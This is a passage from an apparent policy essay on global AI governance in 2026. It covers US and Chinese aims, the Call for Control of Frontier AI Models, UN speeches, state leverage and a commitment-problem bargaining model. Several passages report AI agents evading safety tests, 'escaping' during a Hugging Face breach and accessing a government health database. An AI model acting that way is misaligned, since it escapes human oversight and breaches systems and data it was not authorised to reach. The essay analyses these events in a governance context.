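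The administration's actions fit neither its talk of a hoax nor its dislike of regulation. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Zweifel-Keegan mentions an order, since reversed, that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) writes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* that Bessent has also urged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. Zhou concludes that Washington is moving away from laissez-faire and treating AI as an instrument of national security. That seems right, since Trump's government has interrupted the supply of a product, whereas Biden's order asked companies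 for test results. The administration objects to control by others, not to government power over AI in general, as a negotiator might wrongly conclude from its speeches.

### China's turn to norms and institutions

For years China sought influence over technology mainly through exports. Basu describes how Chinese companies sold 5G networks and facial recognition systems to countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe under a programme called the Digital Silk Road. A country that buys the equipment tends to adopt the technical standards that come with it, so China could shape how others used technology without winning an argument at the UN. It had reason to avoid such arguments, because the United States had brokered the rules of the internet in the 1990s and China had to accept them.

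In October 2023 Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's network of overseas infrastructure projects. Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the initiative asks states and companies to respect other countries' sovereignty, obey their laws and accept their jurisdiction. It also objects to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before Xi presented the initiative. Chinese officials must have drafted the text well before then, but the original controls had already been in force for a year.

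On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, data and infrastructure that AI requires. It dealt with who has access to AI, whereas the American resolution from March had mostly dealt with how to make AI trustworthy. Like the American resolution, it passed without a vote, and the United States supported it. In September 2024 China issued an action plan for carrying it out "on the basis of the principle of sovereign equality" (quoted in Wang). China and Zambia now chair a Group of Friends on capacity-building, which according to Basu has eighty members, including both countries and UN entities.

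Premier Li Qiang unveiled the Global AI Governance Action Plan and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan has thirteen points, on subjects including safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and names the UN as the "main channel" for governance. Wang notes that it commits states to protecting privacy and data but leaves out access to information and freedom of expression. She finds the same emphasis on sovereignty, and the same omissions, in the texts that China negotiates with its partners. In July 2025, for example, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, called digital sovereignty and the right to development the key to global AI governance.

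Basu sees this as a shift from infrastructure and standards towards norms and institutions, and gives two reasons: China has become more confident, because its AI has improved and it thinks developing countries will like a programme built around development, and the United States has withdrawn from the field. Both reasons are sound, but they only partly fit the dates. Xi launched the initiative, and China won its resolution, before Trump returned to office and before DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025. The American withdrawal probably made the new approach more rewarding but did not start it. China has also kept the old approach alongside the new one. Basu himself sees technology exports and UN diplomacy as "two sides of the same coin", since the exports add to China's material power and the diplomacy makes its state-centred model of governance respectable.

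Of the four causes, dependence on others is the most plausible explanation for the change in China's aims. Xi led the country throughout, so there was no change of government, and no accident preceded the 2023 initiative. By then, Chinese leaders had learned from American export controls that a foreign government could cut off their supply of advanced chips, and China has opposed such measures in its AI diplomacy ever since. China also needs votes in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote and most states are developing countries. Offering these countries training and access to technology is a good way to win their votes.

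China has not become less keen on UN oversight of AI since 2023, at least in public, even as it has been catching up with the United States. Relative position therefore explains less than one would expect if states that are behind want limits on everyone and lose interest as they catch up. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, while the United States is. But China now has more to protect than a country that is only trying to catch up, and it has become more guarded about its best technology. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Chinese regulators are reportedly considering limits on foreign access.

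### Loss of control in Chinese statements

Chinese officials long discussed the dangers of AI mainly in terms of rivalry and social order. Wang recounts that China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that could incite subversion. In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six categories of threat to China in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, including the technology contest among great powers. Chen also pointed to the use of AI to choose targets in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran (article summarised by the research firm Trivium China, 2026).

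By July the emphasis had changed. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, includes the line in its collection of statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A week later Zhong Yan (2026), writing on *Qiushi*'s website, used the Hugging Face breach to argue that a growing number of people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong compared the escaped agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong also argues that the European Union regulates too strictly for innovation and that the United States leaves too much to the market, citing the breach as proof.

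The strongest statement followed in *Qiushi* itself on 16 November, when Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article added that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI improvement, systems might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that it may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The editors apparently stood by the passage, since *Qiushi*'s website reprinted it on 27 November in an extract about the challenges of global governance.

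Yet these sentences are a small part of a long essay, and most of the rest is familiar. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture capital, figures the essay credits to the World Bank, and that poorer countries therefore have little weight in negotiations. Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries for repeated rounds of export controls and for small clubs that bypass the UN. The essay recommends monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and red lines that nobody may cross. But as a practical start, it proposes cooperation on subjects that are not very politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects would not keep a frontier model under control, and Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow AI development.

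New information about risk may well have contributed, since the Chinese warnings grew stronger in the months when AI agents were breaking into real systems, and several other governments became more worried over the same period. But the breach at Hugging Face can't explain all of it, because Xi spoke in mid-July, probably before OpenAI had disclosed what its agents did, and the 2023 initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control. Party writers now discuss at length a danger that they used to mention in a standard phrase, which is a smaller change than the *Qiushi* essay suggests when read alone.

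Catching up with the United States may also have made China more interested in AI safety. A country with models close to the frontier has to worry about accidents in its own laboratories. The Tsinghua University scholar Xue Lan calls loss of control the most concerning type of AI risk. In an interview with Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, Xue said that the country now has a responsibility to explore the way forward, as the leading countries did in earlier industrial revolutions. In the United States, the smaller gap seems to have had the opposite effect, because the fear of losing its lead has been an argument against restraint. In June 2026, the American think tank CNAS warned in *Red Lines* that advanced Chinese AI poses "a serious and growing threat" to national security.

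There is little sign so far that Chinese laboratories have to act on the warnings. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". For now, the evidence is that China has changed its position, mainly in ways that don't require it to give anything up. The case that its preferences have also changed would be much stronger if Beijing made its companies test for loss of control, or delayed a model over it.

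### The case that only tactics changed

Another interpretation is that neither country has changed its aim, and that each wants to lead in AI and changes tactics to suit the circumstances. Biden's 2023 order had a section on strengthening American leadership abroad, and his administration also introduced the chip controls. It could support a UN resolution because it had written the text. Trump's officials oppose UN processes that others started. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that once American primacy counts as a matter of national security, the government can treat any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

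China's record fits this reading at least as well. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and MIRI says China has been willing to engage on global governance since at least that year. Wang traces the sovereignty theme further back, to China's campaign over the rules of the internet. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, extend the argument to how countries talk about risk. They argue that the American emphasis on existential danger from frontier models makes Silicon Valley look indispensable, that Europe's emphasis on ethics exports its skill in regulation, and that China's talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The American part of this argument is weaker now that the US president calls the danger a hoax while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic insist it is real.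 The part about China still applies, since Zhong Yan and Qing Yuan both turn a warning about AI into a complaint about the United States.

The desire to lead can explain almost any policy. A state can found a body to lead it, leave a body that it doesn't lead, publish its models to spread its standards, or withhold them to protect its advantage. Evidence against this explanation would be a government accepting a limit that slows its own companies more than its rival's. No government had done so by December 2026, so the explanation has not been ruled out. But it is too general to predict what other states most need to know. Two American administrations that both wanted to lead made opposite choices about whether laboratories had to report their tests and whether the UN was worth engaging with. Both countries have probably kept the aim of leadership. The United States has changed how it ranks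 the outcomes compatible with that aim, but there is little sign yet that China has.

### What UN votes can and cannot settle

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), by the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, uses votes in the General Assembly to estimate each state's position on a single line in each year. This position is called the state's *ideal point*. Broadly, states with high ideal points vote like the United States, while those with low ones oppose the American-led order.

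Older measures simply counted how often two states voted alike. The count can change when neither state has, because the agenda changes. If the Assembly votes on the Middle East twenty times in one year and ten times in the next, the United States and France will seem to have moved closer together. The ideal-point method avoids this by estimating the resolutions along with the states. In simplified form, the pressure on state *i* to oppose resolution *v* in year *t* is

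pressure = β*v* × θ*it* + chance

where θ is the state's ideal point, β is how sharply the resolution divides states along the line, and chance follows a standard bell curve. Each resolution has two cut-points. The state votes yes if the pressure is below the lower one, no if it is above the higher one, and abstains in between.

If a resolution has β = 1 and cut-points at 0 and 1, a state with an ideal point of 2 has an 84% probability of voting no, 14% of abstaining and 2% of voting yes. For a state at −1, the probabilities of yes and no are reversed. If the sponsors then weaken the text until its lower cut-point is 3, the state at 2 votes yes with a probability of 84%, although its ideal point has not changed. A reader who saw only the two votes would think that the state's preferences had changed.

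Bailey and colleagues tell the two apart by using the nearly identical resolutions that the Assembly votes on year after year. If the text is the same, so are its cut-points, and a changed vote is evidence that the state has moved. The repeated resolutions let them put different years on one scale. They also assume that a state's ideal point this year is probably near last year's, which keeps one odd vote from moving the estimate far.

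General Assembly votes on AI reveal almost nothing about how states' preferences differ or have changed. The Assembly adopted both of its 2024 AI resolutions without a vote, so they don't distinguish between states. The 117–2 vote on the UN's scientific panel separates the United States and one other state from the rest, but it doesn't rank the 117 that voted in favor. The few votes on autonomous weapons and military AI concern a different question from the governance of civilian models. The Assembly also hasn't voted repeatedly on the same civilian AI text, which would have allowed a comparison between the Biden and Trump years. The American move from sponsoring a resolution to voting against the panel could reflect a change in preferences, or only that the panel resolution went further.

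A rough calculation shows that an answer is far off. Detecting a shift of one unit, the distance between a typical state and one moderately more friendly to the United States, with 95% confidence would take about 12 yes-or-no votes before the change and 12 after it. This generously assumes that the cut-points are known, that β is 1, and that the state was as likely to vote yes as no on each resolution. Scores based on all UN votes are more precise, but votes on Palestine, nuclear weapons and sanctions dominate them, so they would reveal a shift in American policy on AI only if it came with a shift on everything else. A delegation that votes no to please an ally also gets the same score as one that votes no out of conviction.

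## What other states want, from Europe to the developing countries

Because UN votes reveal so little about preferences on AI, the evidence for the other 191 members is mostly what their leaders sign and say. In September 2026 they did a lot of both. They made four main demands, and many governments made more than one:

| Demand | Some governments that made it in September 2026 | What would meet it |
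|---|---|---|
| Control of frontier risk | Norway, Finland, Canada, Türkiye | Tests before release, incident reports, an international body |
| Access to compute and skills | Bangladesh, DR Congo | Technology transfer, training, a development fund |
| Freedom from early regulation | Argentina, Nigeria | National rules only, or no rules yet |
| A say in the rules | Barbados, South Africa, DR Congo | Negotiations open to every state |

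Pakistan and India do not fit neatly into any of these rows. The demands can also conflict. For example, stricter control might reduce access, because mandatory testing could delay the open-weight models that countries without their own developers rely on.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched the most prominent demand for control on 21 September, the day before the General Debate opened. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders and ministers write that AI systems have recently got around safety tests and broken into real-world systems. They want AI to remain under human control, and make three requests:

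- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

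The signatories use their weakest verb for their most ambitious request, the proposed institution. It would fall between the two weakest of Dafoe's four agencies, because the signatories mention verification but no penalties. They also do not say who would belong to it, how it would vote or who would set the capability levels, so a government that signed to gain a say in the rules has no assurance of getting one.

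Making the tests mandatory would also be difficult, because only a government with authority over a developer, or over a market where the developer wants to sell, can require them. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither country signed. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

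The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are in Europe: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No leader from Latin America or South Asia signed at the launch. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories the next day.

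Most of these governments gave up little by signing, because limits on frontier models would fall on other countries' companies. But some had recent reasons to worry. Australia's prime minister signed two days before disclosing that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

The Call remained open to more leaders, and in November France backed a related text of its own. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The declaration lists the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, results in a standard format and a public repository of test methods, with oversight by national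 authorities. The declaration is more concrete than the September text, and its signatories include some of the companies that would have to do the testing, but only five of the Call's original twenty countries signed it.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The objection is fair because the declaration is voluntary, even though companies promise shutdown mechanisms in it. Comparable test results would still be useful to a small country that can't evaluate models itself.

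### Carney's "technology stability" board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested modeling a new AI institution on one from finance. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, Sam Altman proposed a forum where countries could set AI standards together. Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane in Hemmadi (2026). By September, BNN Bloomberg reported, Carney was speaking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI.

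The G20, a group of large economies, founded the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the global financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It has no founding treaty and can't fine anyone. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen economies agree on standards, write them into national rules, and then review one another's progress. An AI board of this kind could start quickly because parliaments wouldn't need to ratify a treaty. It could also include both the United States and China, which already belong to the financial board.

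An AI board modeled on the Financial Stability Board would suit some states much better than others. South Africa is the Financial Stability Board's only African member, and some 70 economies outside the board take part only through regional consultative groups. An AI board with the same structure would consult most developing countries without making them members. Peer review is also slow, and it works best when members want to keep one another's trust, which is hard to expect of the United States and China.

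Carney has been flexible about who should lead. At a meeting in June, he agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to anonymous sources cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Dario Amodei proposed at the same meeting that countries cooperate on access to frontier models and on a trade in chips that would exclude China. Five months later, Carney discussed AI with Xi Jinping. Canada's official summary recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Carney also proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents.

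The next day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). He had also wanted common standards in June, but by November he was open to a wider range of partners. His strategy seems to have changed while his preference stayed the same. It is less clear how much effort Canada would put into this, since its AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested in September that the government wasn't taking a leading role internationally.

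### How Europe and Britain changed their emphasis

In 2023 the European Union was finishing its AI Act, which treats AI largely as a matter of product safety. Suppliers have more duties when a use of AI poses a greater threat to health, safety or basic rights. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models late in the process. France, Germany and Italy tried to soften these duties that autumn, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral.

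The EU then shifted its emphasis towards competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion to invest in AI, and in the same week the Commission dropped its proposed law on AI liability. That November it proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. The G7, to which the EU and three of its members belong, moved in the same direction. According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the leaders recognised any risk in only about one in six of the commitments in their 2025 statement on AI.

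In 2026 risk returned to the agenda, this time with a fear of dependence. The G7 Research Group describes two shocks before the Évian summit. Anthropic's Mythos model exposed how vulnerable the members' computer systems were, and then Trump signed an order that barred foreigners, including G7 allies, from the best American models. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to such models. European governments therefore wanted both protection from the most capable models and guaranteed access to them.

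Von der Leyen signed the Call for Control that September, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states were among the signatories at launch. The EU's conduct at home suggests that it became less keen on regulating everyday uses of AI but stayed concerned about frontier models. Its 2025 proposal would have delayed the rules on high-risk uses but left in place the main duties on developers of the largest models, which had applied since August 2025. Those duties were an obvious candidate for delay because American companies and their government disliked them, so leaving them in place suggests that the EU had not simply lost interest in safety.

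Britain had no AI law in 2023 and sought influence by convening other states. According to a UK government press release, the countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, endorsed a declaration that frontier AI could pose substantial risks through misuse or loss of control. Britain also founded the first government institute for testing frontier models. In February 2025, under a new government, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, giving more attention to crime and national security and less to bias. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests, since it kept testing frontier models.

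Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards, which makes Britain's absence from the Call for Control surprising. Britain may have stayed out because it hopes to broker an agreement with Washington, which opposes the text, or merely because it is afraid of annoying Washington. The G20 talks should help to show which explanation is right.

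### What governments said at the UN

The leaders who signed the Call for Control were concerned mainly with the dangers of AI, but many speakers at the UN that week were more worried about being left out. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected statements from eleven governments in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, made the clearest case against early regulation, arguing that government control of AI gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised investors no preemptive regulation, limited liability for companies that operate AI agents, and tax incentives.

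Delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but also saw uses in health care, education, farming and government. Estimates of how much Africa could gain from AI vary widely. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), the World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that sub-Saharan Africa's economy would gain about 4% over a decade, or roughly 0.4% a year. A government that believes the World Bank will see much more harm in delay than one that believes the Fund.

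Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council, where Pakistan held an elected seat, that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This concern is reasonable. If developers agree to slow down, someone has to decide who may train which models, and that is likely to be the states and companies that already have the best ones. A limit on new training could then preserve their lead and leave latecomers to buy access on the leaders' terms. Pakistan has long made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and which Pakistan never signed. How far the concern applies depends on the rule. A cap on only the largest training runs would not affect a Pakistani developer for years, but a ban on capable open-weight models could hurt it immediately.

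India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them. He was demanding freedom from other countries' rules, which would still let India regulate its own companies as strictly as it liked. Jaishankar also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with developing countries. India therefore presents itself as a supplier of AI as well as a country that wants more access to it. So does South Korea, whose president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub to ensure everyone shares in the basic benefits of AI.

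Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her demand is about procedure, so a government could agree with it and still want rules as light as Argentina's. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI. For small states, much depends on where the talks take place. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) contrasts two meetings held within about six weeks. The G7 invited the heads of AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian. The UN then convened all 193 members in Geneva, the only one of the two meetings where Barbados had a seat.

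Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo made similar requests and also demanded a say. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries can't be "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere, and shouldn't simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka supported a fund for building skills and infrastructure, and linked AI to the country's cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and also pointed to the continent's minerals.

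These demands fit the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which African ministers endorsed in July 2024. The strategy, which covers 2025 to 2030, aims to obtain the benefits of AI, build skills and infrastructure, limit risks, attract investment and strengthen cooperation. It presents AI mainly as a means of development and leaves much of the work to national governments. It has not produced a common African position on frontier AI. Kenya and South Africa signed a call for mandatory testing in the same week that Nigeria warned of paranoia.

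### What a speech can show about a preference

A leader's annual UN speech has to cover wars, debt, climate change and much else, so a passage on AI is some evidence that the government considers it important. The wording also shows which arguments the government expects to persuade its audience. But neither reveals the government's preference. Dar's sentence about gatekeeping would suit a government that fears frontier AI and wants a fair way to slow it down, but also one that wants no slowdown and chose this objection because it sounds the most respectable.

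In November 2023, Nigeria under President Tinubu endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of substantial risks, but Tinubu's 2026 statement dismissed paranoia. He may have changed his mind about the danger. But the same preference could have produced both positions, because the Bletchley text required nothing of Nigeria, whereas by 2026 other governments were calling for mandatory tests and a new institution.

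A single document can mislead readers about a government's priorities. A reader of the Call for Control alone would conclude that South Africa's government cared most about frontier risk, though Lamola's speech alone might suggest that minerals and industry mattered most. What a government does at home is better evidence, as with the United States and China. Milei's promises will be easy to compare with the laws Argentina later passes.

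### Markets, minerals, energy, votes and legitimacy

The European Union has leverage over AI companies because they want to sell there. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever their developers are based, so the EU can impose obligations on American companies that most signatories of the Call for Control could not impose alone. A company can respond by keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a model in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The threat of withholding products becomes stronger as European hospitals and banks come to depend on foreign models. India's huge number of users gives it similar leverage, though a smaller share of them pay.

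The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has already shown that it can use this as leverage. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later set annual quotas at less than half its 2024 output, and the price more than doubled. But Congo has much less leverage over AI than over the cobalt market, because most cobalt goes into batteries and an AI chip contains very little of it. China refines most of the world's supply, so it could use a disruption to its own advantage. Congo also has more urgent things to bargain for than AI rules. In December 2025 it signed a minerals partnership with the United States on the same day as a peace accord with Rwanda.

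Lamola's call for *beneficiation*, or processing ore in the country that mines it, addresses part of this weakness. Buyers find it harder to replace a refinery than a mine if few other refineries exist. China, which refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, restricted exports of them in 2025 and obtained a trade truce with Washington. No African producer has comparable control over a material that chipmakers need, and building a refining industry would take many years and a lot of electricity.

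States with cheap energy, such as the Gulf states, Norway and Iceland, have leverage because data centres need so much electricity. But companies can usually build elsewhere if one country sets awkward conditions, and the Gulf states also need American permission to import the best chips.

African states hold 54 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, or 28%. Assembly votes can overcome American opposition, as they did with the UN's scientific panel, whose second in-person meeting Barbados was due to host in November 2026. But no Assembly resolution can force an American or Chinese company to submit to a test.

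Legitimacy matters most where a rule depends on many governments' cooperation. An incident-reporting system needs reports from the countries where the incidents happen, and a ministry that had no part in writing the requirement may not bother to comply. There is therefore a practical reason for Mottley's demand as well as a moral one. The practical reason is weaker for a limit on training frontier models, which the United States and China could mostly impose by regulating their own companies.

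### Can swing states gain from the rivalry?

A *swing state* here is a country that can work with either the United States or China and has something both want. Jared Cohen of the bank Goldman Sachs made the general argument in 2023 that such states can gain from the rivalry between great powers. In AI, they might do so by playing the two countries off against each other or by brokering agreements between them.

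When a swing state plays the United States and China off against each other, it is much like a seller in an auction, and what it can gain depends on how much the lower bidder is willing to offer. Suppose the United States would offer chips, loans or concessions on rules worth up to 10 units for a country's cooperation, and China would offer up to 6. The United States then has to offer only slightly more than 6. If China can offer no more than 2, the country gets little more than 2, even though its cooperation is still worth 10 to the United States.

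By this reasoning, swing states should get better deals on models than on advanced chips, because Chinese open-weight models are a serious alternative to American ones, while Huawei makes only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does. For example, G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. A year later, the American and Emirati governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates gained a lot but gave up some freedom to switch sides, because an American supplier can make future chips and software updates conditional on good behaviour. Swing states also compete with one another. If several offer similar land, power and money, Washington can choose the one that asks for the least.

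Brokering between the United States and China requires both to want a go-between. Carney has dealt with both Washington and Beijing, and Burnham hopes to do something similar through the G20. A broker can be useful when the two sides won't talk directly, or when they need a text that neither has written. In 2026, however, the two countries set up their own AI dialogue and incident channel, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi.

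## Why agreement is hard when power is expected to shift

A broker can help the United States and China find terms that both prefer to an unrestrained race, but it usually can't make either keep those terms after the balance of power changes. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. The deal fails because a state that will be stronger later can't credibly promise not to use its strength. This can happen even if both governments understand each other perfectly and neither is especially aggressive.

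In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that because war destroys lives and resources, there is always some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational leaders may still fail to reach it because each side bluffs about its strength and resolve, or because no authority above them can enforce it. Without such an authority, a declining state that doesn't expect to be attacked later may still attack now "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

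Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russian military power grow. A Russian promise not to press its interests in the Balkans too hard was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have pressed them anyway and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

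The same reasoning applies to actions short of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds one mechanism behind preventive wars, coups, civil wars and politicians' efforts to shield policies from their successors. In each case, someone accepts a loss to lock in a share of future benefits while they still can. A state that leads in AI might do this by cutting a rival off from chips, or by writing standards with a few allies.

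### A model with two rounds

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each of two rounds. The leader is strong now but expects its power to fall relative to the rising state's. If it acts alone in round one, it gets a share *p* of the benefit in both rounds but loses *c* once. If it waits until round two, the share it could get by acting alone falls by *D*. The discount factor *d* is what a benefit of 1 in round two is worth in round one.

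1. Acting alone now is worth *p* + *dp* − *c*.
2. In round two, the leader could get *p* − *D* − *c* by acting alone, so the rising state offers it that much and no more.
3. In round one, the most the rising state can offer is the whole benefit, 1.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(*p* − *D* − *c*).

The leader acts alone if that is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to:

*d*(*D* + *c*) > 1 − *p* + *c*

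With *p* = 0.7, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, acting alone is worth 1.23, and the outcome depends on how far the leader expects to fall:

| Expected fall (*D*) | Most the leader can get by waiting | Worth of acting alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 1.23 | Agreement possible |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 1.23 | Agreement possible |
| 0.4 | 1.18 | 1.23 | Leader acts alone |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.23 | Leader acts alone |

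Agreement fails once *D* exceeds about 0.34, the point at which the leader expects its share from acting alone to fall by about half. Below that point, agreement is possible but can be very one-sided at first. If *D* is 0.2, the rising state has to give up at least 87% of the first round's benefit, which its own citizens might not tolerate.

Whether the leader acts alone depends much more on its present strength, *p*, than on the cost, *c*. If *p* is below about 0.58, no later fall in its strength is large enough to make acting alone worthwhile, because the leader does better by taking the whole first round and nothing afterwards. Doubling *c* raises the threshold only from 0.34 to 0.36, because a leader that waits would face the same cost later, so the rising state can offer it less.

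The threshold also depends on how long the future is. In Fearon's version, the rounds never end, so the rising state can give up at most one round's benefit in exchange for a permanent gain. With the same numbers, a fall of only about 0.03 then causes a conflict. Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fraction of all later benefits, so a longer future means a larger loss. If that fraction is a tenth and the states are very patient, the fall has to exceed about 0.11 to cause a conflict.

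The figure of 0.34 is therefore not an estimate for the real world. Powell's general condition is more useful. Bargaining fails if the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is the whole benefit minus what the two sides could secure separately. Powell emphasises large, rapid shifts, but the dissertation *Commitment and conflict* finds that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they last long enough.

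### What a binding promise is worth

If the leader expects a fall of 0.5, it will get only 0.1 in round two. It needs about 0.26 for waiting to be as good as acting alone, because 1 + 0.9 × 0.26 is roughly 1.23. The rising state would gladly promise this, since it would keep 0.74 of the second round, worth 0.67 in advance, but would get at most 0.57 if the leader acted alone. When round two arrives, however, the rising state would rather keep 0.9, so the leader won't believe the promise unless something makes it binding.

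This is why the founders of international bodies ask for entrenched votes or vetoes, which protect them after their strength declines. The figure of 0.26 is based on the leader taking everything in round one. If it takes only 0.7, the promise has to be about 0.59. A founder that takes less at the start therefore has reason to demand more protection for later.

But a veto makes a promise binding only if members can't ignore the body by leaving without serious consequences or training a forbidden model in secret. In principle, an outside party could enforce the promise. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to any state that broke an agreement, which would give them an important role in making one. However, China is very unlikely to accept them as neutral guarantors, because the Netherlands already applies export controls against it and Beijing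 claims Taiwan as its own territory.

A rising state can also limit its own gain in power. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which gave the others less reason to attack. A country with a large lead in AI could similarly share chips or models.

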